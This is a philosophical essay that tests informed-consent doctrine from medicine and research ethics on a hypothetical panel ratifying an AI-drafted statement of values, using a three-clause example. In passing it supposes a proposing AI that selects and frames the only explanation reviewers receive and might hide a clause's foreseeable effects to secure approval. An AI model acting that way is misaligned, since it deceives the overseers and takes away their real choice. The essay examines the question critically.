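# Informed consent as a standard for approving AI values that reviewers cannot understand

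## What informed consent requires, and what reviewers of AI-drafted values are asked to do

Informed consent is the permission that a person gives, knowingly and without pressure, for something that nobody would otherwise have the right to do to them. Surgeons need it before they operate, and scientists need it before they experiment on people. Some plans for advanced AI rely on a similar kind of permission. An AI system drafts a statement of the values on which it or a successor will act, and a group of people accepts or rejects it. Their approval raises a special problem when they cannot evaluate the draft, either because its effects are too complex to foresee or because it rests on ideas that no human has. Medicine has debated a version of this problem since the mid-twentieth century, because patients also agree to things they do not understand.

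### Consent and its conditions

Cutting open a stranger's back is a serious assault, but a surgeon who makes the same cut in a patient who has agreed to it does nothing wrong. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd called this the moral magic of consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats making such interventions permissible as the main function of consent in medicine. Without consent, a substantial intervention on a competent adult is generally impermissible, even if every doctor recommends it. Consent also covers only a particular act under a particular description, so a patient who agrees to a biopsy has not agreed to have anything else removed, even if the surgeon thinks it should be.

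Consent is valid when it makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. If a surgeon lies to a patient about an operation, the patient's signature on the consent form gives the surgeon no right to operate, even if the patient meant it. The philosopher Tom Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), similarly defines valid consent as consent that releases someone from a duty, and mentions five conditions that bioethicists commonly set for it.

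The first condition is capacity, which means the person must be able to make the decision. A small child or an unconscious patient lacks capacity, so a proxy decides or the patient's earlier instructions apply. Disclosure means telling the person the facts relevant to the decision. Understanding means the person grasps those facts, and how well they must grasp them is the most contested point in the doctrine. Voluntariness is freedom from coercion, manipulation and other controlling influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take coercion to be roughly a threat to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they agree. The last condition, authorization, is the act of giving consent, such as signing a form or holding out an arm to a nurse with a needle.

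Disclosure and understanding can each occur without the other. A surgeon can disclose everything to a patient who understands none of it, and a patient who is a specialist in the disease may understand everything without any disclosure.

### From Nuremberg to Canterbury

For most of medical history, doctors were expected to do very little to obtain informed consent. One Hippocratic text advised them to "conceal most things from the patient". This changed first in research. In 1947, after trying doctors who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps, American judges at Nuremberg set out ten rules for experiments on people, now known as *The Nuremberg Code*. The first rule makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must have legal capacity, must choose without force or deceit, and must have enough "knowledge and comprehension" to make an enlightened decision.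 The experimenter must explain the experiment's purpose, method, duration and reasonably expected hazards. Everyone who initiates, directs or engages in the experiment also has a personal duty to check the quality of the consent, and may not delegate it.

In ordinary medical care, the duty to inform patients came from lawsuits. American law had long treated an operation without permission as battery, but a doctor could satisfy that rule by telling the patient what kind of procedure he planned. On the traditional account, which LSU Law's *Informed Consent* takes from a Professor Katz, this changed with the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957). Martin Salgo had woken with paralysed legs after doctors injected dye into his aorta to X-ray it, and the doctors admitted that they had not explained the possible dangers. The court wrote that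 a physician is liable for withholding facts that a patient needs for "an intelligent consent", and may not play down known dangers to obtain consent. It also allowed physicians some discretion with frightened patients, so long as they still disclosed what "an informed consent" requires, but it did not explain how to do both. Salgo lost his award because the court reversed the judgment over faulty jury instructions on a different point.

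The case of Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old FBI clerk-typist, made it clearer how much a doctor must disclose. In the winter of 1958–59, Canterbury went to a Washington neurosurgeon, William Spence, with severe pain between his shoulder blades. Spence suspected a ruptured disc and said he would have to perform a laminectomy, which removes the back part of a vertebra. Canterbury did not object or ask what the operation involved. His mother asked by telephone whether it was serious, and Spence told her it was no more serious than any other operation. The day after the surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed with nobody there to help, and within hours the lower half of his body was paralysed. He was still on crutches at the trial nine years later.

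At that trial Spence testified that paralysis follows about one percent of laminectomies even without a fall, which he called "a very slight possibility". He thought it bad practice to tell patients about the risk, because knowing might put them off surgery they needed.

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed a trial judge who had ruled for Spence and the hospital without letting the jury decide. Most courts at the time measured disclosure by what doctors customarily told their patients. The D.C. Circuit rejected that standard, reasoning that the choice of treatment belongs to the patient and that a rule based on custom lets the medical profession control what the patient gets to know. It asked instead whether a risk was "material", meaning that a reasonable person in the patient's position, so far as the doctor knows or ought to know that position,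 would probably give it weight in deciding whether to go ahead.

A risk's weight depends on how often the harm happens and how bad it is. The chance of paralysis was only one percent, but paralysis is a grave harm and Canterbury had come in with nothing worse than back pain, so a jury could reasonably find that Spence should have mentioned the risk. The threshold for disclosure is rough. Among the earlier decisions the court cited, one required disclosure of a one percent chance of hearing loss, while another excused a doctor's silence about a 1.5 percent chance of losing an eye.

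The court allowed doctors to withhold information that would itself harm the patient, for instance by making a rational decision impossible. But it held that a doctor may not withhold information merely because the patient might refuse treatment, which was Spence's reason.

Canterbury still lost the case. A patient also had to show that a prudent person who knew of the risk would have declined the operation, and at the second trial the jury sided with Spence. In *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78*, the nurses' association AORN says this was because Canterbury had agreed to a second operation after the first left him partly paralysed.

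### What the doctor said and what the patient grasped

The argument in court was about what Spence had told his patient. The D.C. Circuit said in a footnote that a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to convey the information has done his duty, even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor's, does not fully grasp it. The court also warned that the label "informed consent" could mislead people into thinking that the patient's comprehension decides the case.

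The judges cared whether patients understood, and expected understanding to follow from a decent explanation. They wrote that a doctor need only set out the options, aims and risks in plain terms, and that it would take an "exceptional patient" not to follow this "at least in a rough way". That seems right for a laminectomy, where the doctor can explain that the surgeon will remove some bone from the spine, that this may relieve the pain, and that about one patient in a hundred ends up paralysed. The whole approach depends on such an explanation being possible.

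Research ethics requires more. *The Belmont Report*, in which a national commission set out principles for American research on human subjects in 1979, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It makes investigators responsible for "ascertaining that the subject has comprehended the information". This duty grows with the seriousness of the risks, and the report suggests that a written or oral test may sometimes be appropriate. The commission also doubted that either of the usual legal standards for disclosure was adequate for research. One follows medical custom, but research happens where there is no common understanding yet. The other requires disclosing what a reasonable patient would want to know, but a volunteer who does not need the procedure may want to know considerably more than a sick person who does. The commission proposed "the reasonable volunteer" as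 a better standard.

The rules now in force are worded more mildly. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires researchers to give people the information a reasonable person would want, begin with the key points, and organise the information in a way that "facilitates comprehension". SACHRP, a federal advisory committee on research with human subjects, points to a companion rule against consent forms that merely list isolated facts. HHS guidance also refers to "facilitating" understanding. The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research, takes a similar approach and puts more emphasis on plain language, according to the trade publication Clinical Leader (2024). A researcher can facilitate comprehension without the subject understanding anything. Research ethics is therefore concerned with what the subject understood, but much of what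 a regulator can enforce concerns the form and the conversation, much as in court.

Dougherty distinguishes description understanding, which is grasping in basic terms what one is agreeing to, from context understanding, which is grasping its purpose, risks, benefits and alternatives. Canterbury had description understanding, since he knew that Spence was going to operate on his spine to repair a disc. He lacked much of the context understanding, because he did not know about the one percent risk of paralysis. The old battery rule required doctors to reveal only the basic nature of the procedure, and *Salgo* and *Canterbury* added the facts a patient needs for context understanding. Philosophers disagree over whether consent is valid without context understanding, and Dougherty thinks it often is not.

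Description understanding is usually an easy requirement to meet. It doesn't require a correct belief about what will happen. A patient who expects a camera down the throat, and says that a biopsy would be fine too, has consented to the biopsy. But on Dougherty's account, the patient does need the concepts and imagination to represent what they are consenting to, so someone with no idea what a biopsy might be could not consent to one in this way.

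### A draft in three clauses

A value specification is a statement, in words or formal terms, of the values an AI system is to act on. The AI system that drafts it and submits it for approval is the proposer, and the people who accept or reject the draft are the reviewers. Ratification is the reviewers' acceptance of the draft, which puts it into force. Coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, fits this arrangement if people get a final say over the result.

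Consent matters because a powerful system that acts on values nobody has accepted arguably wrongs the people it acts on, even if it treats them well. Ratification is supposed to remove that wrong, as a patient's consent does for a surgeon. The reviewers are roughly in the position of Canterbury, the patient, while the AI proposing the values is in the position of Spence, the surgeon, and also writes the only explanation the reviewers receive.

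Capacity and authorization seem easy to arrange, because the reviewers are competent adults and they vote. Disclosure and voluntariness depend heavily on the proposer's honesty, since the proposer selects and frames the facts. Understanding can fail even if the proposer is perfectly honest, as an invented example shows.

In a hypothetical case, a proposer has drafted a value specification for an AI system that will run much of public administration. A panel is reviewing three clauses.

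Clause A forbids the system from deceiving its users. The reviewers know what deception is and have probably deceived others and been deceived themselves. They can think of awkward cases, such as a patient who does not want to hear a prognosis, and ask how the clause would apply. They have description understanding of clause A and a fair amount of context understanding.

Clause B sets out in one line how the system weighs people now alive against people not yet born. A person born *t* years from now counts for 1/(1 + *t*/100) of a person alive today, so someone born a century from now counts for a half and someone born nine centuries from now for a tenth. If births hold at about 130 million a year, the people born in the coming century will together outweigh the eight billion or so now alive, and the combined weight of future people will keep growing, without limit, the longer humanity lasts.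 A reviewer could easily miss this and think the rule favours the present, but could check it with a calculator. Reviewers who understand the clause would still have very little idea what the system would do, such as which hospitals it would leave unbuilt and which sea walls it would pay for instead, because that depends on thousands of forecasts that the panel can neither make nor check.

Clause C requires the system to protect something for which people have no concept. The proposer offers a gloss, "roughly, fairness among the lives that a person might have led", but warns that it is wrong in some important cases, which the proposer cannot describe any better. The reviewers know every word of the gloss, but it describes only a similar value, and the system will act on the value itself. It is doubtful that the reviewers have even description understanding of clause C. Asking questions will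 not help them much. The D.C. Circuit required doctors to volunteer information because few patients could identify the right questions without some prior explanation, and the reviewers lack that explanation.

*Canterbury* only partly settles the questions about clauses B and C. Under its reasoning, a proposer would be at fault if it hid a foreseeable result of clause B for fear that the panel would vote no, which was also Spence's reason for withholding a risk. A proposer that, like the panel, could not foresee the result would be excused, because the court accepted that a doctor cannot disclose a risk he does not know of. The judges had no reason to consider a proposer that knows the result but cannot explain it to any human.

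### Where medicine stops being a guide

Medicine gives each person a veto over what happens to their own body, but no one person has a similar natural claim over a value specification. Public health may be a closer comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that governments change traffic rules in ways that alter accident rates on a large scale, and that hardly anyone thinks they need every citizen's consent. A panel's consent may not bind people who never sat on it, but that is a question about political authority, separate from whether the panel itself has validly consented.

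There is also no settled profession with a track record here. The *Canterbury* judges refused to let medical custom decide what a patient should be told, but they still relied on medical experience, because Spence could say "one percent" only after surgeons had performed a great many laminectomies. Courts can also call other surgeons to testify about what the risks were. Nobody has tallied how ratified value specifications turn out, and there may be no independent expert who understands clause C better than the panel does. The Belmont commission's point about custom applies more strongly here than it did to research in 1979.

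Approval of an AI's values may also be irreversible. *The Nuremberg Code* lets a subject end an experiment that has become unbearable, and *The Belmont Report* lists the chance to withdraw at any time among the things that researchers should normally offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with selling a car or casting a vote, where a change of mind comes too late. Although a laminectomy is hard to undo, a patient can call it off up to the last minute, and if it goes wrong, surgeons can tell the next patient. Once a sufficiently powerful system has been given a value specification, reviewers might be unable to withdraw their approval or use what they learned in a later case.

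These differences support opposite conclusions. The comparison with public health suggests that individual consent may be the wrong thing to ask for. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for demanding consent is strongest where an intervention is risky, has a high impact and involves contested values, and where the practitioner has little supervision. All of these conditions could hold for a proposer with a draft like this one.

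There are four views of what the panel's approval of clauses B and C would mean. The strictest is that approval without understanding is not consent, so ratification gives the system no new permission. The second is that consent can be valid with little understanding, provided that the disclosure was honest and nobody forced or tricked the panel. The third is that the approval is deference, which means accepting a judgment because of who made it without being able to assess its grounds, and that its worth depends on how well justified the panel's trust is. The fourth is that the approval is an empty formality, because the reviewers would have said yes to almost anything the proposer showed them.

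## The view that approval without understanding is not consent

On the strictest view, a panel that votes for clause C without understanding it has not consented to it, even if the proposer was honest and the panel deliberated at length. If the system then acts on the clause, it does so without permission, like a surgeon operating on a patient who signed a consent form in a language she cannot read.

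The appeal of this view is clearer if we suppose that the proposer has two candidates for clause C. The gloss about fairness among the lives that a person might have led fits both equally well, and they differ only in the cases that the proposer cannot describe. The panel would hear the same words about either one and would presumably vote the same way. So if the proposer submits one and the panel approves it, the choice between the two values was still the proposer's. That defeats the purpose of asking people, if the purpose is to let them decide which values the system acts on.

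Medical practice also gives the view some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor who discovers that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk ought to make some effort to explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent and worked with similar patients. This would be hard to justify if consent required only a good explanation. Conversely, a surgeon who needs an operation in her own specialty can give informed consent without anyone explaining it to her.

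### Consent as authorization

The most influential version of the strict view in medical ethics comes from Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), a chapter of their history of the doctrine. They argue that people use "informed consent" in two senses. In the first sense, consent is informed if it satisfies an institution's rules. Under a North Carolina statute they cite, a signed form was valid even if the patient had not understood the information in it, as long as a reasonable person would have. In the second, informed consent is something a person does, which they call autonomous authorization.

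A person can also authorize a procedure without satisfying the rules for consent. In one of their examples, a nineteen-year-old agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin after detailed discussions with the transplant team. She has authorized the operation, but nobody under twenty-one can legally consent to surgery in her state, and her parents sue the hospital.

To give an autonomous authorization, a person must substantially understand what someone is proposing, be substantially free of control by others, act intentionally, and authorize the other person to go ahead. A well-considered refusal would meet every condition except the last. Faden and Beauchamp explain that condition with the example of a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal but does not give permission for it. To authorize something is to use one's own right or power to give someone else the right to act,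 and to take on some of the responsibility for what follows. A person must realise that she is doing this in order to authorize anything.

The view requires substantial rather than full understanding, so it does not imply that nobody ever consents. In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their textbook on biomedical ethics, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress say that full understanding is an ideal people rarely reach in ordinary choices, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the kind of decision.

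Clause C fails the understanding condition at any reasonable threshold, because the reviewers cannot distinguish the value they are approving from similar ones. Under the ratification rules, a majority vote may be enough to put the draft into force, in which case the vote is effective in the way that the North Carolina signature was. But a vote for clause C would be what Faden and Beauchamp call a "false positive", a consent that satisfies the rules without being autonomous. They think we should judge such rules partly by how many false positives they allow.

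Faden and Beauchamp allow a way around this, since a patient can autonomously authorize a doctor to make all the decisions about her treatment. Beauchamp and Childress discuss a similar case, in which someone signs a consent form without reading it. Depending on the context, she may have authorized her physician to proceed, but she has not authorized the procedure, because she lacks material information about it. The panel might likewise waive its choice and leave it to the proposer, but it would have to do so knowingly and understand how much it was giving up. Reviewers who answered only a question about clause C have not made such a waiver.

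Clause B is harder to place, because the reviewers can understand the rule itself quite well, and a careful reviewer could follow every step in calculating its effect. If births hold at 130 million a year, everyone born in the next *T* years has a combined weight of about 13 billion × ln(1 + *T*/100). The people born over the next nine centuries therefore have a combined weight of about 30 billion, nearly four times the population now alive.

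But as Dougherty reads them, Faden and Beauchamp also require understanding of the risks, benefits and alternatives, and the panel cannot connect the 30 billion to any hospital or sea wall. Spence could have told Canterbury about the risk of paralysis in one sentence, but the corresponding facts about clause B come from thousands of forecasts. The threshold determines how many of those facts the panel must understand, and a draft that will affect everyone and may be impossible to withdraw seems to call for a high one. So the strict view probably rejects approval of clause B too, though the case is weaker than for clause C.

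### Consent as communication

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue for a similar requirement on different grounds. On their account, a surgeon who seeks consent is asking the patient to waive the usual obligation not to cut people open, and the patient waives it by agreeing. Consent is therefore a form of communication and can fail in the same ways as other communication.

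According to the book review *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), Manson and O'Neill think bioethics has a poor picture of how communication works. It pictures the doctor as a container of facts, which flow through a conduit into the patient. But patients doubt what they hear, misunderstand it and draw their own conclusions, so a speaker has to fit the message to the audience. Manson and O'Neill emphasise norms including intelligibility, relevance, accuracy and honesty. Dougherty describes the result as a meeting of minds, in which one party understands what the other has to disclose.

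No statement of clause C can satisfy all of these norms. Reviewers can understand the gloss, but the proposer has already said that it is wrong in some important cases. No reviewer would understand an exact statement of the value. If the proposer is honest about this problem, the panel will know that the communication has failed, but it still will not understand the value.

In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, O'Neill (2001) argued that people consent to specific propositions describing limited aspects of a situation, and that their consent does not transfer even to closely related propositions. A man who agrees to a blood test has not thereby agreed to a test for Huntington's disease, even if the laboratory could run both on the same sample. On this account, a panel that agrees to the gloss has agreed only to the gloss. If it agrees to weigh people by their date of birth, it has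 not agreed to leave a certain town without a hospital, even if the system would treat the first as a reason for the second.

It is less clear how strict Manson and O'Neill would be about clause B. They argue that consent can never be fully specific, and the review of their book reports their worry that increasingly demanding standards leave doctors to choose between hypocrisy and paralysis. Dougherty nevertheless counts them among those who require comprehensive understanding. *Advance research directives*, an article on consent to research given in advance, instead presents their approach as separating the validity of consent from how much the patient understands. On either reading, consent requires some successful communication, and there is none for clause C.

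*Advance research directives* also points out that if one person consents to what another is doing, a third person has neither an obligation nor a right to stop it. Wrongly counting a vote as consent is therefore more serious, because an auditor alarmed by what the system did under clause C would have one less reason to step in.

### Which consequences a person has to understand

In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski sketched an AI that would follow something like the strict standard. It would take a course of action only if the person it serves wanted it and understood its consequences. A household robot built this way would do nothing until it was confident that its owner had read the instruction booklet. She could then consent to discuss what her commands meant, which would allow the robot to ask questions and warn her about likely results. Demski does not want the robot to ask about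 everything, so if it knows that she likes cream in her coffee, it can infer her consent and add the cream.

Nobody understands all the consequences of anything, so the proposal needs a way to tell which ones matter. Demski gives the example of a robot that goes to the shop to buy bananas for its owner. Its movements disturb the air slightly, and through the butterfly effect they change which hurricanes later destroy which cities. The owner knows nothing about these enormous consequences, but Demski thinks she can still give informed consent to the trip, because there would have been hurricanes anyway and she has no reason to expect the new ones to be worse.

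Suppose the robot can find a way of walking to the shop that sets off a series of severe hurricanes and causes an economic collapse. Demski says the owner would have to consent to this separately. The relevant difference seems to be that this walk foreseeably changes the overall pattern of things people care about, while the first walk only changes the details unpredictably.

This gives the strict view a more reasonable standard for clause B than requiring reviewers to understand thousands of forecasts. Not knowing which of two similar towns will go without a hospital is a bit like not knowing which city a hurricane will hit. A large general shift of money from hospitals to sea walls is more like the economic collapse, and the reviewers would need to know about it. If the proposer can predict the shift and roughly estimate its size, the panel could perhaps consent to clause B after all. The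 proposer might also be able to predict how clause C would affect incomes or life expectancy, but it still could not explain what the clause protects, which is the reason for having it.

Demski admits that his approach does not avoid the main difficulty of teaching an AI human values, and he expects essentially the same conceptual problems, possibly more. The robot has to infer what its owner believes in order to tell whether she is informed, and it has to infer what she wants in order to tell whether she consents. Ratification has a further problem, because a proposer that certified the panel's understanding would be judging how well its own explanation had worked.

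He also leaves open two questions that bear directly on a value specification. One is whether a robot should simply follow people's preferences about consequences they lack the capacity to understand. The other is how anyone could approve an action that affects the whole future, since this would seem to require everybody's consent.

### Consent to AI systems in general

In the magazine feature *Despite Doomsday Warnings*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says of the companies releasing chatbots that "They're running an experiment on 8 billion people", and that he doesn't think any of us consented to it. Other remarks in the feature suggest that nobody could have, if consent requires understanding. Yampolskiy says that nobody can meaningfully explain something with a trillion parameters, or that if they can, the explanation is the model itself, which the listener cannot comprehend.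 The feature adds that programmers do not know how more capable machines will react to instructions.

The argument from explanation seems too strong. A patient can understand an operation without knowing everything about her spine, and Faden and Beauchamp ask only for substantial understanding. A short, incomplete explanation of an AI system might be good enough if it covered what matters to the people affected. The argument from prediction is harder to answer, because Spence had a figure he could have disclosed, while a developer who has no idea how often a system will do serious harm has no such figure.

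Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, make a narrower version of this point about personal data. They describe a voice actor who records speech for a system that will narrate audiobooks. The same model could later produce hate speech, political endorsements or financial advice in the actor's voice. They argue that the actor can consent to the recording but cannot meaningfully consent to outputs that nobody could foresee. The reviewers of clause B are in a similar position, since they see the rule but not the decisions it will lead to.

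Hodel and Kotut (2025), in *AI Has No Rights*, base a proposal for regulation on this standard: AI systems should affect only people who have explicitly approved them. An operator would write an "alignment statement" covering the system's purpose, the norms behind it, and its risks and benefits for the people it is likely to affect. Those people, including ones who never use the system, would then decide whether to approve it, and would receive compensation for the effort of understanding it. Anyone who could show that a system had affected them without their approval, or in a way inconsistent with what they had approved, could file a complaint.

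Their example is a high school teacher who wants a language model to help with quizzes and grading. The parents and the school might approve it for one school year. If they later found that the teacher's information about the model's environmental impact was wrong, the teacher would stop using it.

The proposer could not write an honest alignment statement that explained Clause C. Later complaints would also fail, because nobody would know what the panel had approved, and so nobody could show that the system had departed from it.

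Even clause A would have too few people approving it. Hodel and Kotut suggest scoring a system by the share of affected people who approve it, and approval by a panel of a hundred in a country of fifty million would give a score of at most 0.0002 percent. Clause B also affects people not yet born, who cannot approve anything. Hodel and Kotut concede that their ideal is infeasible in practice and offer it as a way to rethink regulation.

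### Ants and anteater farms

Canterbury lacked a fact that he could have understood if told, because he knew what paralysis was. With Clause C, reviewers lack the concepts they would need to understand it. This is hard to illustrate, because any example a reader can follow uses concepts people already have.

Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines humans who serve ants. The humans are supposed to do what the ants would want, as understood through the ants' own concepts, and short fictional memoirs describe different ways of arranging this.

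In one memoir, the humans feel deep satisfaction when they kill an anteater that threatens an ant colony. They therefore breed anteaters on farms that cover a large part of the land, and release them next to the colonies in order to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first. If the ants understood this, they would think it worse than having no humans around. But they could not have anticipated it, and neither a longer consent form beforehand nor an explanation afterwards would help, because they cannot understand the concept of an anteater farm.

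The analogy may exaggerate how far apart people and AI systems will be. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligent AI would understand each subject only about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study, perhaps with help from AI. People could then still usefully weigh in on its decisions. He doubts that we can be confident of this, and mentions that we still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century of work on it. If he is wrong, the panel may eventually be able to understand clause C, though with great difficulty, and under the strict view the proposer should keep teaching it to them.

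### The price of insisting on understanding

Another of Conitzer's memoirs shows how much harm the strict view could do. This time the humans may study the world freely, but they may take only actions the ants can recognise, a rule meant to prevent schemes like the anteater farms. Then a deadly fungus appears. The humans identify it, lead infected ants away from the colony and keep other ants from following. They cannot develop an antifungal under the rule, because doing so is too far beyond any action the ants could understand. The fungus keeps spreading and many colonies collapse.

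The same complaint comes up in medical research. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* criticizes the autonomous authorization view for stopping people who lack substantial understanding from joining studies, even when joining would probably fit their preferences.

A defender of the strict view can answer that the antifungal and the anteater farms look much the same to an ant, because in both cases humans are doing something incomprehensible for reasons they cannot explain to the ants. If the ants' approval were enough to license the antifungal, it would also license the farms, and ants who trusted the humans would presumably approve both. So the collapse of the colonies does not show that the ants' approval would have been worth anything.

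The best reply, though, is that acting without consent is not always wrong. Dougherty imagines a refugee trapped in a shelter partly destroyed by mortar fire. A medic has three options. Pulling the refugee out at once carries a 50 percent risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers, who could do it safely, carries a 10 percent risk that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee. Propping the shelter up with a beam would crush the refugee's foot. The two share no language, but the medic uses gestures to convey the idea of moving the refugee, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

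Dougherty thinks the thumbs-up does not justify the move, even though the medic has made every reasonable effort to explain, because the refugee knows neither the risk of paralysis nor the alternatives. Since valid consent is impossible, the medic must do whatever is in the refugee's best interests, as if the refugee were unconscious.

The humans in the memoir could likewise reason that they should use the antifungal because the ants would otherwise die, but should not pretend that the ants agreed to it. The colonies collapsed because of a rule against doing anything the ants could not understand. One can hold the strict view, which is a claim about what counts as consent, without adopting that rule.

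This reply works, I think, for the antifungal, but much less well for clause C.

Ants already try to survive, so the humans can appeal to an interest the ants themselves have. Clause C, however, protects something that no human has ever wanted or missed. In Conitzer's last memoir, a council of humans decides that ants would probably want to travel near the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts that the question of what ants would want here has a meaningful answer, because ants that could understand it would have to be different from real ants.

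Someone also has to judge what the panel's interests are. The medic is human and knows what it is like to fear paralysis or death, and other medics could review the decision. With clause C, the only available judge may be the proposer, whose judgement the panel was supposed to check. A strict theorist who will not rely on the proposer has to leave clause C out of the draft and accept whatever is lost. Conitzer allows that people might settle for limits of this kind, but asks that they acknowledge them.

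## The view that consent can be valid with little understanding

If valid consent requires substantial understanding, much ordinary medical research is proceeding without valid consent. Since the 1980s, studies have found that many volunteers in clinical trials think a doctor has chosen the trial treatment for their benefit, an error called the therapeutic misconception. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, observe that few people have demanded that the trials stop in response, although most ethicists consider it an egregious wrong to experiment on competent adults without their consent. The profession may be complacent, but several philosophers think that the usual standard is mistaken and that consent needs much less understanding than the official codes suggest. If they are right, the panel might be able to consent to clause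 C after all.

### Trials that are good for the people in them

Gopal Sreenivasan made an influential case in *The Lancet* in 2003 that consent can be valid with little understanding. In a later version, *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007), he says that the standard view mistakes an ethical aspiration for a minimum standard and makes researchers wholly responsible for producing comprehension. Researchers should try to be understood, but it does not follow that consent is void if they fail.

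Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, sets out Sreenivasan's argument before criticising it. Enforcing comprehension would endanger valuable research, so the requirement needs a strong justification. The obvious one is that understanding lets people protect their interests. But suppose a trial is past the first phase of testing, and an ethics committee has confirmed that the medical benefit to participants justifies the risks, without counting any benefit to science. A volunteer's interests are then safe even if she is wrong about the odds, and Sreenivasan calls her consent "perfectly valid". He still expects her to know what consenting means and to have a basic description of what she will undergo, such as injections.

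Bromwich replies that hardly any trials fit this description. Researchers need data, so they order scans, biopsies and lumbar punctures that patients do not need for their own care. Even a trial comparing two standard treatments is therefore usually a little riskier than ordinary care. Studies that only record how patients fare under normal treatment are among the exceptions. But those patients are right to think their care is meant to benefit them, so they do not have the misconception Sreenivasan wanted to excuse.

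The argument is even harder to apply to the panel. It holds that ignorance is acceptable because someone independent has already checked that the arrangement is good for the ignorant person. Economists and demographers could perhaps do that for clause B, but an ethics committee would understand clause C no better than the panel does. It is also unclear why a favourable check should make consent valid, since a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would help.

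### Disclosure as a protection against control

Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich give a more general argument, which does not depend on the research being good for anyone. Suppose a researcher tells a volunteer about two risks of a drug and warns that there may be others that nobody has discovered. He understands all of this and agrees to take the drug. If she has told him everything she knows, his consent seems valid, even if the drug later turns out to have a third risk. If she knew about the third risk and kept quiet, his consent seems invalid. He understands the same things in both cases, so a lack of understanding cannot explain the difference.

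A defender of the standard view could say that the volunteer must understand whatever the researcher knows and has reason to think relevant. Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, object that this requirement gives the right verdicts without explaining them. If understanding matters because it lets the volunteer protect himself, it is hard to see why the amount he needs should depend on what the researcher happens to know. If he must instead understand every relevant fact, including those not yet discovered, nobody can consent to research.

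They argue that a researcher who withholds a relevant fact takes control of the decision, much as she would by threatening the volunteer. They call this fraudulent disclosure, although it does not require bad intentions. Their main example is a 1963 experiment in which three researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into twenty-two chronically ill patients to learn how quickly a weakened body would reject foreign cells. The doctor who obtained most of the consents described the injection as a skin test for immunity or resistance, and said that a lump would form and disappear within a few weeks. He did not say that the cells were cancerous or that the procedure was an experiment. The researchers thought the type of cell did not matter, because the body would reject any foreign cell, and they worried about "the phobia and ignorance that surrounds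 the word cancer".

Bromwich and Millum argue that this worry counts against the researchers. If the researchers expected the word to frighten patients into refusing, they had good reason to think patients would find it relevant. Spence had made the same mistake with Canterbury. So the consent was invalid because the researchers withheld information they had reason to disclose, and we don't need to decide how much biology the patients should have understood.

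On this account, a researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the person's decision, and judges that the person would reasonably expect to hear it. This usually leaves out idiosyncratic concerns. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich 2018) gives the example of Miguel, a cancer patient who would have refused an experimental injection if he had known that the lead investigator had a bushy beard, because beards make him extremely anxious. His consent is still valid, because it never occurred to his doctor that the beard might matter. A proposer that could predict what would sway each reviewer could not plead this kind of ignorance, and might have to disclose far more than any doctor does.

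The manner of disclosure also matters. A researcher who explains the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish controls that person's decision as much as if she had said nothing. Bromwich and Millum extend this to a doctor who learns at a conference how often patients confuse research with treatment, but keeps explaining her studies the same way. Knowing about this confusion gives her a power over patients' decisions that she did not have before. A capable proposer would presumably know a great deal about the mistakes reviewers make.

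The account's implications are less clear if every possible explanation fails. Bromwich and Millum say that proper disclosure gives a person a fair opportunity to understand. They discuss Dawn, an asthma patient who gets bored with a readable consent form after two minutes and stops reading. Her consent may be valid because she had the opportunity to understand and didn't take it. The reviewers of clause C never have that opportunity, so even an honest proposer does not meet the standard for proper disclosure. The 2021 paper, however, criticises researchers for using explanations that they know don't work when better ones are available, and there may be none for clause C. An honest proposer is not withholding anything it could convey, so it is probably not guilty of fraudulent disclosure.

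### The three things a person must understand

Someone who understands nothing cannot consent. If a patient mishears a request to draw his blood as a question about traffic, his "yes" does not give permission to draw it. Millum and Bromwich conclude that a person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. They think nothing else is needed, so her consent can be valid even if she doesn't know the risks or the purpose. For example, I can lend you my car for an hour without knowing why you want it.

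Most of the difficulty is in the phrase "what she is consenting to", because people can describe any act in many ways. A blood draw is "doing something to your body", and it is also a sequence of molecular events that neither doctor nor patient could follow. Millum and Bromwich choose the description by asking what consent does. It changes what one person is permitted to do to another, so the patient needs to understand the permission he is giving. He must know that the doctor may put a needle in his arm and take some blood, and he would not know this if he thought she was an artist who wanted to draw his arm.

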